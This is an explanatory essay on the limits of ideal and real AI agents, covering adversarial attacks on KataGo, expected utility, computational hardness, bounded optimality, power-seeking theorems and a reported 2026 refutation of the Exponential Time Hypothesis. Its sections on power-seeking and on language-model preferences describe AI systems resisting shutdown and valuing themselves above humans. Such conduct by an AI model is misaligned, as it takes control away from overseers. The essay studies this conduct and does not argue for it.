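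KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon lost almost every game. But after further training, it won 47 percent of its games against an updated KataGo that explored about 4,000 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three kinds of repair against newly trained adversaries:

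- KataGo's own extra training had continued for more than a year by May 2024. An adversary still won 56 percent of games against that month's network, even when it explored about 65,000 positions per move.
- Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender produced a version that lost few games to earlier attackers. The last attacker still won 42 percent of games against it at the same high setting.
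- Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design that relates distant parts of the board more directly, led to losses in 78 percent of games at that setting.

Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring. One instead tricked KataGo's December 2023 network into giving away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91 percent of games when KataGo explored about 500 positions per move, though it worked less well against deeper search.

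The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. Another new adversary won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version when that version searched about 500 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it searched about 4,000. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually fix the problem. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while under attack, which none of the tested versions could do. No one appears to have published a proven repair since then.

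An agent can therefore plan far better than people without planning optimally, and it can still have faults. An opponent has to find those faults to exploit them. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's by training against a copy of it that never changed, for the equivalent of more than 2,000 days on one high-end graphics processor. Someone who faced a superhuman planner only once, without a copy to practise on, might never find its weaknesses.

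## The agent that pursues its goal without error

KataGo's only goal is to win at Go, but it can still lose a nearly won game by making a mistake. An agent that pursued its goal without error might be uncertain or unlucky, but it would never take an action that looked worse, given what it knew, than another available action. Economists and decision theorists usually describe such an agent as an expected utility maximizer.

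### Expected utility and the money pump

A utility function u gives each possible outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent likes better. If P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, the expected utility of the action is

EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) u(o)

and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose you can walk to the station and be sure of catching a train worth 8 to you. You could also wait for a bus, with a 60 percent chance of catching an earlier train worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of missing both. Walking scores 8 and waiting scores 6, so you walk. AIXI is a maximizer of this kind, with total reward as its utility and probabilities from Solomonoff's prior.

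John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent can fit this description without calculating anything. It acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function if its preferences meet four conditions. It can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, tiny changes in probability never reverse a clear preference, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never changes which of the two it prefers.

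An agent that breaks these conditions may end up worse off by its own standards, as in the example philosophers call a money pump. Suppose someone prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a cent for any swap they like. They start with an apple, pay a cent to swap it for a plum, another to swap the plum for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. They are back to having an apple, but have three cents less.

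In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued from cases like this that advanced AI systems will come to maximize expected utility, because otherwise they could accept trades that guarantee a loss. The philosopher Adam Bales argues that all three claims behind this kind of prediction are false. Harris's summary of his paper identifies them as the claims that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what a maximizer will do.

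There are good reasons to doubt each of them. Circular preferences among fruit are harmless if nobody offers trades that exploit them, and finding and removing every inconsistency takes effort that might be more useful elsewhere. KataGo remained far better than human professionals even though amateurs could exploit it.

An agent can also avoid exploitation without a utility function. Someone might have no preference between a career in law and one in music, and still have none if the law job paid slightly more. They can't compare the two careers, so they break the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. They might swap the better-paid law job for the music job, and then the music job for the worse-paid law job. But they can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up.

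Knowing that an agent maximizes some utility function isn't enough to predict what it will do, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. The person who trades fruit in a circle maximizes one that gives 1 to the exact sequence of trades they made and 0 to everything else. We also need to know what the agent values, and we can't learn that from the money pump.

Omohundro's argument still has some force. Developers and competitors have a reason to remove inconsistencies that cause large losses, so we should expect AI systems to become more consistent in those cases. This is a much weaker prediction than that they will approach the ideal everywhere.

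### The cost of working out the probabilities

An ideal maximizer is logically omniscient, so it has its probabilities without computing them. Real systems have to compute them, often with a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes' values. A hundred yes-or-no variables have 2^100 possible combinations of values, but if none has more than three direct causes, the tables need at most 800 numbers.

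Even with a short description, a Bayesian network can be hard to use. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. His proof starts with a list of conditions on switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". Deciding whether some setting of the switches meets every condition is a standard NP-complete problem.

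We can turn the list into a network in which a fair coin sets each switch, one variable for each condition records whether it holds, and a final variable records whether they all hold. The final variable has a nonzero probability of being true if and only if some setting of the switches meets every condition, so even telling whether a probability is zero is hard.

An agent that has not observed anything can roughly estimate a probability by simulating the network many times and counting how often the event occurs. But in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that once the agent has observed something, even finding an estimate within a fixed error below one half is NP-hard.

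A small construction shows why. Suppose there are 20 switches, and we add one special coin and 40 ordinary ones. The agent learns that one of two things happened:

- The special coin landed heads, and the random setting of the switches met every condition.
- The special coin landed tails, and all 40 ordinary coins landed heads.

The chance of forty heads in a row is about one in a trillion. If even one setting of the switches works, the chance of picking it is about one in a million, so the special coin almost certainly landed heads. If no setting works, the coin certainly landed tails. Even an estimate of the probability of heads that was off by 0.4 would be enough to tell whether a working setting exists. Simulation fails because the agent's observation would hardly ever occur in a simulated run.

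These results assume that P ≠ NP, or a similar conjecture for methods that use random choices. They concern the worst case, and some cases are easier. If the arrows form a tree, for example, a program can calculate exact probabilities quickly. An AI can therefore reason well about many situations, but no fast method is likely to give it the right probabilities in all of them.

### Why a fast maximizer must separate its choices

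Choosing the best combination of actions can be hard even when the probabilities are simple. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) studies people who make many choices at once, such as an investor trading dozens of assets or a shopper in a large grocery store. If there are n choices with k options each, there are only n × k options in total but k^n possible combinations.

In a variant of one of Camara's examples, you can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, and you don't mind which kind. You choose one of two tickets for an apple. The low ticket wins an apple if a die lands on 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the high ticket wins one if it lands on 5 or 6. You face the same choice for a pear, and the same roll decides both.

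For each fruit considered alone, the low ticket is better because it has a two-thirds chance of winning, rather than one third. But if you take the low ticket both times, you get two pieces of fruit on a roll of 1 to 4 and none on a 5 or 6. Taking one low ticket and one high ticket guarantees you something to eat, which raises your expected utility from 2/3 to 1.

Choosing separately would have been safe if your utility were additively separable, meaning that it was a sum of terms with one for each choice:

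u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

The best combination then consists of the best option for each choice, as it did for the planner with 400 projects that don't affect one another.

Camara proves that if P ≠ NP and the order of the choices doesn't matter to the agent, essentially the only agents that can always maximize expected utility in polynomial time are those with additively separable utility functions. Such an agent makes each choice without regard to the others, which psychologists and economists call narrow choice bracketing.

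The proof for the fruit example uses switches again, and each condition involves only two of them. Finding the setting that meets the most conditions is NP-hard. We create one fruit for each switch and a die with one face for each condition. A fruit's "on" ticket pays if the die lands on a face whose condition is met when the fruit's switch is on, and its "off" ticket pays if the die lands on a face whose condition is met when the switch is off.

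You then get some fruit on a roll exactly when your tickets, read as switch settings, meet the condition on that face, so the best combination of tickets gives the best setting of the switches. Anyone who could always choose the best tickets quickly could also solve the switch problem quickly. Camara finds a similar translation for every utility function that treats the choices alike but isn't additively separable.

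An investor who cares only about total income and dislikes risk might have the utility √(x₁ + x₂ + …), which is not separable. So an investor who cares only about total income, maximizes expected utility and always decides quickly must be indifferent to risk.

If the choices are not interchangeable, a somewhat richer method is possible. In Camara's example, someone deciding where to live and whether to buy sunscreen or a winter coat can plan their purchases separately for each possible home and then choose the home. His proof that a fast maximizer must always use some method of this kind assumes a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that would be false if the refutation announced in 2026 is correct. The result about interchangeable choices assumes only P ≠ NP, and Eurasia Review notes that the announced refutation leaves that question open.

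Camara also shows that, under a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, a fast agent whose choices are consistent with some utility function cannot, for many objectives, guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff, however small. But some fast agents that violate the conditions for expected utility can guarantee at least half of it. One such method goes through the fruits in order and picks whichever ticket adds most to those already chosen. In the small example, it picks the low ticket for the apple and then the high ticket for the pear, which is the best combination.

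This weakens the money-pump argument considerably. An agent with limited time may lose more by being consistent than it would lose to the few people who exploit its inconsistencies.

Hard cases may be rare. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara imagines a method that finds the best option within a minute for 99 percent of menus but needs a year for the rest. A sensible person would stop after a minute and accept something worse in the remaining 1 percent. Camara agrees that this may be perfectly reasonable, but correctly points out that it isn't maximization, because the standard definition requires the best choice every time. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an agent that chooses perfectly 99 percent of the time, and such an agent would be formidable.

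### Satisficing and the best program for a machine

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed a less demanding account of choice, which he called satisficing. A decision-maker sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer of at least £300,000, without listing every offer that could arrive later. Simon added that people raise their aspirations when good options are easy to find and lower them when they are not.

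How much this costs depends on the aspiration level. Suppose one offer arrives each week, equally likely to be any amount between £200,000 and £400,000, and each week of waiting costs £5,000. A seller who accepts anything above £300,000 waits two weeks on average and ends up with about £340,000 after costs. The best possible threshold is about £355,000, which is also the average amount a seller using it would keep. The £300,000 threshold loses only about 4 percent by comparison, and finding the best one would require the kind of calculation that satisficing is supposed to avoid.

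Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian suggested in 1995 that the designer should do this work instead of the agent. They call an agent bounded optimal if it runs the best program for its machine:

l* = arg max_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E)

L_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V is the expected utility of running program l on that machine in environment E. The formula maximizes over programs rather than actions, so V already includes any utility lost while a program computes.

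One of their examples was a mail-sorting machine that receives a letter every second. One program reads 99 percent of addresses correctly but takes two seconds per letter, so it misses every other letter and sorts 49.5 percent of the mail correctly. Another reads 90 percent correctly and takes one second, so it sorts 90 percent. The faster program is better on this machine, but the more accurate one would be better on a machine twice as fast.

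Unlike a perfect reasoner, a bounded optimal agent always exists for a machine with finite memory, because the machine can hold only finitely many programs and one of them must be at least as good as the rest. Finding that program may be extremely hard, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard, which roughly requires a program to do as well as the best one when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. Programs that meet either standard can still make mistakes, and Camara's results suggest that the best ones will sometimes be inconsistent.

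### Do agents seek power only if they are perfect?

Many worries about AI concern its tendencies and don't require it to be perfect. Staying switched on and gathering resources would help with almost any goal, so an AI might do both whatever its goal was. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for optimal agents in a Markov decision process.

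The idea of the proof is to shuffle the rewards. Suppose a door on the left leads to one room and a door on the right leads to a hall with three rooms. The four rooms contain prizes worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. The best prize is on the left in 6 of the 24 possible arrangements, so an optimal agent goes right in the other 18.

More generally, whenever the left door is the best choice, swapping the left room's prize with any one on the right makes the right door the best choice. Each arrangement that favours the left can therefore produce three that favour the right, and no two swaps give the same result. Turner and colleagues extended this argument to larger environments in which one action leaves open copies of all the outcomes that another does, plus others. For an agent, letting someone switch it off resembles choosing the left door because it leads to one outcome, while staying on leaves many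 possible.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the agent only has to be retargetable, not optimal. Roughly, an agent is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one outcome to others. A satisficer that picks at random among the rooms with a prize of at least 3 goes right three-quarters of the time, averaged over the 24 arrangements. So does an agent that always looks for the worst prize.

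The proof counts settings and does not depend on how well the agent performs. If every setting that sends the agent left has three variants that send it right, and no variant is counted twice, then at least three-quarters of the settings send it right. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always goes left wherever the prizes are, because that agent is not retargetable.

The tendency to keep options open therefore doesn't require an ideal agent. But it is less clear what the theorems imply about trained systems. Turner, now one of the critics, came to think that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study for predicting what training produces. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that rewards strengthen some of a network's computations without necessarily becoming its goal. If so, shuffling the rewards may not change the trained system's goals in the same way.

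The theorems also give every arrangement of rewards equal weight, whereas developers choose what to train for. A company that trains a system to accept being switched off is deliberately looking for one of the less common arrangements. So the theorems are a reason to check whether a trained system resists being switched off, but they don't give the probability that it does.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

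The worry about a misaligned AI is usually that it will pursue the wrong goal steadily and skilfully. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether the mistakes of today's language models look like that. They gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between runs. The model's error-incoherence is the share of its total error that comes from variance. A model that always makes the same mistake scores 0, and a model whose mistakes cancel out on average scores 1.

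On coding tasks, the researchers recorded which tests the model's program passed. If the model passes a test in a share p of runs, its error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias squared and p(1 − p) is variance. Suppose one model always passes the same half of the tests and never passes the others, while another passes each test in half of its runs. Both have the same average score, but the first has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second has one of 50 percent.

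The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general knowledge questions, 500 real software problems and questions about the models' attitudes to things like being disconnected. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. In all settings, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

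Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared runs on the same question. On the science questions and the software problems, the longer half of the runs was considerably more incoherent than the shorter half but about equally successful. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that long reasoning may often be a sign that a model is unsure, rather than the cause of its inconsistency.

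Larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy general knowledge questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, errors were equally or less consistent as model size increased, though the trend was noisy and Llama 3 models did not follow it.

The researchers got a clearer result from a simpler experiment, in which they trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

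Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and found that averaging E of them divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. If bias squared and variance are both 0.1, averaging ten answers reduces the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 50 percent to about 9 percent. They note that an agent usually can't undo its actions and try again. It could still draft a plan several times before acting on it.

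They conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence for this is weak because they measured differences between runs rather than confusion within a run. Suppose a model passes a test in 27 of 30 runs and fails in the same way in the other three. Its error is 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 90 percent. An AI that carried out the same well-organized theft in one run out of ten would get the same score.

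The choice of tasks also matters, because nearly all of them have clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues believe that training did not meaningfully reward the wrong thing on these tasks. They accept that where training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting systematic error could come to dominate as models improve, and this is the case that worries people concerned about misalignment. The models they tested also date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones can handle much longer tasks.

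Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Of all the ways a complex system could behave, only a tiny fraction exactly optimize a fixed goal. But the same is true of playing excellent Go, and training produces systems that do that. Even if no system can optimize a goal exactly, one can come close enough to be dangerous.

### Coherent preferences in larger models

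*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) found what looks like the opposite trend. It used utility functions to study the coherence of independently sampled preferences in language models. The preferences were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. Some were alarming, including cases in which a model valued itself above humans. The paper concludes that meaningful value systems have already emerged in these models, and it proposes methods for controlling them.

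The two findings are compatible because they concern different abilities. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's preferences agree with one another, while Hägele and colleagues mostly measured whether it gets the same result each time it attempts a task. A model could have consistent preferences and still perform a task inconsistently. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models were more consistent on easy questions.

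The results come closest to conflicting on questions about a model's own attitudes. When Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between two answers in almost every run. However, they chose this example because the answers varied unusually widely. A model that is nearly indifferent between two options may also vary in which one it chooses, while its other preferences fit together well.

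Bales's doubt about prediction applies here too. A utility function that fits a model's stated preferences may not predict what the model does over several hours with access to tools. Researchers could test this by recording a model's stated preferences, then running it many times on a long task and checking whether its actions favour the preferred outcomes.

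## The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a presumed limit reported false in 2026

Some hardness results about planning and choice assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every method for solving a certain kind of puzzle takes time that grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Researchers relied on it for 27 years. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that it is false. An agent that beats this presumed limit is therefore possible, though it would gain almost nothing by doing so.

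### The puzzle and the hypothesis

Computer scientists call the puzzle 3-SAT. It resembles the switch problems that Cooper and Camara used in their hardness proofs. Each switch is on or off, each condition mentions at most three switches, and the question is whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. A small example is

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

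where x₁ means that switch 1 is on. Turning on switch 2 alone meets all four conditions, while turning on all three switches breaks the second and the fourth. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would prove that P = NP.

There are 2^n settings of n switches, but nobody has to try them all. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618^n steps. *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Gaspers, 2019) lists a newer method that makes random choices and takes about 1.307^n steps. For 100 switches, these methods reduce the work from about 10^30 steps to about 8 × 10^20 and 4 × 10^11, respectively.

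The three running times, written as powers of 2, are 2^n, 2^(0.69n) and 2^(0.39n). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the number in front of n cannot be brought arbitrarily close to zero. Their hypothesis is that for some c > 0, no program solves every 3-SAT puzzle in 2^(cn) steps, even when allowed an extra factor that is polynomial in the length of the puzzle.

A stronger version, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerns k-SAT, in which a condition can mention up to k switches. Under it, the best possible number in front of n approaches 1 as k increases, so the advantage over trying every setting almost disappears. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist now at MIT, thought that the strong version was false. In slides for a talk, *On the Strong Exponential*, he called this a minority opinion and joked that no one would prove him wrong in his lifetime, since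 that would require proving the hypothesis, which would also prove P ≠ NP.

Researchers used both hypotheses to show that known methods were close to the best possible. For example, we can look for k people who all know one another in a network of n people by checking every group of k, which takes roughly n^k steps. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, every method needs an exponent that grows in proportion to k. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that "hundreds if not thousands" of lower bounds are based on the hypothesis. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* cites Anthropic's estimate of more than 800 papers. One researcher, Daniel Lokshtanov, said about 50 of his papers could be affected, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

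### Two proofs on the same day

OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released its own a few hours later. Both companies credited AI models with the discovery. GeekWeek reports that the two models found nearly identical proofs on 16 October. OpenAI then had three outside scientists spend ten days making its version easier to read, and some academics criticized the company for choosing its own experts.

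Both companies also wrote their arguments in Lean, the language Alpöge used for the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs with weaker bounds. For each ε > 0, Kintali gives a separate method that solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps times a polynomial. This is enough to refute the hypothesis, which requires a single c > 0 such that no method solves 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(cn) steps.

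The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed the result two days after the announcements, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast".

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are helping to organize an independent review. In an interview in The Standard, Williams said he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred the discovery to come from a person who could explain how they thought of it. Paturi said that a company's announcement cannot replace an assessment by the research community.

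The reviewers do not appear to have published their conclusions by the end of November. Among other researchers, Brunner and colleagues call the hypothesis false without qualification, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers only to preprints that "claim to refute" it. Since there are now two Lean proofs and two simpler versions written by people, an error that would save the hypothesis seems very unlikely.

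### How the algorithm works

OpenAI's paper contains two main methods, one of which takes up most of the paper. Dias and Lima (2026) explain this one in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*. The method counts the settings that meet every condition, which is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists.

Suppose 100 switches are split into two groups of 50, and no condition involves switches from both groups. We can count the settings of each group that meet its conditions, then multiply the two counts. This requires checking 2 × 2^50 settings, about 2 × 10^15, instead of 10^30. In hard puzzles, however, many conditions involve switches from more than one group, no matter how we divide the switches.

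The method changes the conditions so that the puzzle divides into separate parts, then calculates the count for the original conditions. Dias and Lima's example has three switches and two conditions, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". Five of the eight settings meet both conditions. The puzzle does not divide as it stands, because both conditions involve switch 2.

We write 1 for on and 0 for off, and give the condition "a or b" the score a + b − ab, which is 1 if a setting meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. We multiply the two scores for each setting and add up the products for all eight settings. The total is 5, the number of good settings.

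We now replace x₂ in the second condition with the blend (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is a number we can choose. The total becomes 5 − 2T. When T = 0, this is the original puzzle. When T = 1, the second condition becomes "x₃ or x₃" and no longer involves switch 2. Switches 1 and 2 then have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total follows a straight line with slope −2, so going back from T = 1 to T = 0 raises it from 3 to 5, the correct count.

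In a large puzzle, the total follows a more complicated curve. Determining that curve requires its height, slope and higher rates of change at several values of T. At each of these values, some links between teams remain, which the method handles by going through every combination of a few summaries, such as how many switches in each team are on.

Smaller teams are quicker to count but need more summaries, and using fewer values of T requires more rates of change. The proof's main achievement is to balance these trade-offs so that their combined effect grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0. OpenAI's second method combines small tables of numbers along a network and gives a slightly better bound.

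### Why the discovery changes little in practice

Apart from a polynomial factor, the better bound on the number of steps is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O stands for a constant that the formula leaves out. The bound improves on 2^n slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, then with 65,536 switches, or 2^16, log n is 16 and log log n is 4. The exponent is n × 4/√16, which equals n, so there is no gain over 2^n. With 2^64 switches, the exponent is n × 6/8, or three quarters of n.

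The new method should also be compared with the older one that takes about 2^(0.39n) steps, rather than with trying every setting. If the constant is 1, the new exponent does not fall below 0.39n until there are about 10^168 switches, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

The real constant may be much larger than 1, and OpenAI's paper does not give it. Using natural logarithms this time, Dias and Lima calculate that a constant of 2 would make the new bound better than 2^n only beyond about 10^32 switches. A constant of 3 would raise this threshold to 10^126, and a constant of 10 would raise it to 10^3517.

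They also traced the constants through the proof for OpenAI's second method. For puzzles with only a few conditions per switch, the proof guarantees a gain over trying every setting only if the number of switches and conditions has more than a billion binary digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) concludes from a simplified model of the running time that algorithms of Anthropic's type cannot help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 switches, even with the best tuning.

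These figures apply to the current algorithms and proofs, and different ones could do better. Impagliazzo told AFP that the result poses no security threat now. He added that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough and that later extensions might require stronger encryption.

### Which hardness results survive

A lower bound that assumed the hypothesis has lost its proof, but as Computational Complexity points out, it may still be true. For example, it may be impossible to find k mutual acquaintances much faster than by checking every group of k, but researchers need another reason to believe it.

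The new algorithms also don't speed up every problem in NP. A program can translate the courier's problem into 3-SAT, but the translation creates so many switches that the algorithms offer no advantage. The best known method for n towns still takes roughly 2^n steps. To solve every NP problem in subexponential time this way, a 3-SAT method would need an exponent smaller than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01, once n is large enough, and the new exponent is far larger.

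Problems that translate more compactly do benefit in theory, such as choosing as many guests as possible so that no two are enemies. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* notes that a compact translation is harder to find if the solution must be connected, like a set of linked towns. The natural translation then needs about n log n switches, which makes the new exponent larger than n.

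Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the failed hypothesis with an older, weaker one published by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt in 1990. They prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no program solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. This would rule out an exponent of n^0.99, for example. The new algorithms do not contradict it, because their exponent, n log log n / √log n, is larger than n^0.99 when n is large.

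Many of the old lower bounds follow from the 1990 hypothesis with slightly smaller exponents. For 3-SAT puzzles that one can draw on a flat page without crossing lines, the Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out any method whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The 1990 hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49, but it is too coarse to recover bounds that depend on a logarithm in the exponent, so some results become weaker. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) rebuilds lower bounds on a different assumption, also weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

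### Claimed proofs of real hardness

On 23 November both companies published proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that a certain computation is hard. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.

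For a larger table, both quantities are sums of products, with each product using one number from every row and every column. In the determinant, half of the products have a minus sign. A 13-by-13 table has more than six billion products, but Gaussian elimination finds the determinant without listing them. It takes roughly n³ steps for an n-by-n table, or about 2,000 for this one. Nobody has found a comparably fast method for the permanent.

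Valiant defined two classes of such calculations. Roughly, VP contains those that need only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent. He conjectured that the two classes differ, which would mean that the permanent cannot be computed with a polynomial number of these operations.

The conjecture is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but proving it would not prove P ≠ NP. Valiant's circuits can only add and multiply, while an ordinary program can also inspect the digits of its inputs and act on them, so a theorem about the circuits does not cover every program. A correct proof would still be an unconditional hardness result about a natural problem.

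RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Anthropic published about six hours before OpenAI and that the two arguments differ in places. Both companies supplied Lean versions. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, but there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians. NDTV quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

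The checkers make a mistaken step unlikely, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is better supported for now, because O'Donnell and Kintali have already worked through and rewritten its argument.

OpenAI published nine more papers the next day. Root.cz describes one that claims to beat the fast Fourier transform, which has been the standard method for breaking signals into frequencies for over 60 years. The new method would reduce the number of steps from about n log n to about n√log n. For a million data points, it would take four or five times fewer steps if the constants are equal. Another paper claims a method for multiplying two n-by-n tables in about n^2.25 steps, and a proof that no method using only arithmetic can achieve a smaller power. If both papers are correct, the presumed limit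 for Fourier transforms was too pessimistic, and multiplying tables by arithmetic alone has a proven limit that researchers had not been able to establish.

### P versus NP and the rumours

P versus NP remained open at the end of November 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied that P ≠ NP, but its failure does not imply that P = NP. There is still no known polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT.

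A proof that P ≠ NP would have to rule out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. In Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), the complexity theorist Michael Sipser says there is "no road map" for finding such a proof. In one recent failed attempt, a published article claimed to prove that solving SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, requires exhaustive search, which would imply P ≠ NP. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, replied that the argument made an unjustified assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

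The VP and VNP papers made Aaronson more hopeful. Basu and Sabin quote him as feeling "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far away. RBC-Ukraine reports more cautious reactions from two computer scientists. Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented but said researchers need time to study the proofs. Varun Kanade of Oxford thought P versus NP would probably require further new methods.

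Aaronson also wrote that several sources he considered reliable had made him "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back "bombshells" about cryptography. This is still a rumour, since he did not name the sources and no company has published such a result. It also isn't evidence that P = NP, because an AI could find a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break some widely used encryption, even if no fast method exists for NP-complete problems.

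### How firm the other impossibilities are

The failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis affects some limits on ideal agents and leaves others untouched, depending on what their proofs assume.

| Limit | Unproved assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No program can decide whether every program halts | None | Unchanged |
| No polynomial-time program plays generalized Go perfectly under Japanese rules | None | Unchanged |
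| No polynomial-time method finds exact probabilities in every Bayesian network | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| A fast maximizer must treat interchangeable choices separately | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| No polynomial-time method finds nearly best plans for every robot with informative sensors | Exponential Time Hypothesis | No longer follows |
| A fast maximizer must use a similar method when the choices are not interchangeable | Stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | No longer follows |

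Slightly weaker versions of the last two results may still follow from the 1990 hypothesis, as Brunner and colleagues showed for many others.

The evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis was largely that many talented people had failed to find a much faster algorithm, and much of the evidence for P ≠ NP is of the same kind. Such failures count for less when AI systems can find methods that people missed. But P ≠ NP is a much weaker claim. It would be false only if 3-SAT had a polynomial-time algorithm, whereas the new algorithms refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a saving too small to matter for any puzzle that people could write down. It was therefore reasonable for Aaronson to lower his confidence in P ≠ NP by only two percentage points when the companies announced their proofs.

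## Does intractability keep AI weak? The arguments and replies

Hardness results, including those that survived 2026, limit people as well as machines. Several writers have nevertheless used them to argue that AI will never be much more capable than people, or that nobody can build human-level AI in practice. Both arguments need an assumption beyond the theorems, about resources, data or which tasks matter, and critics usually attack it.

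### Better minds that are harder to design

In an "intelligence explosion", AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones. The technologist Ramez Naam argued against a fast explosion in two blog posts, which the writer Gwern quotes at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

Naam compares designing minds to computational chemistry. Chemists can buy trillions of times as much computing power per dollar as in the 1950s, but large molecules are still hard to simulate because the work grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, the number of steps grows with the square of the molecule's size. Naam says that if the difficulty of designing a mind also grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself.

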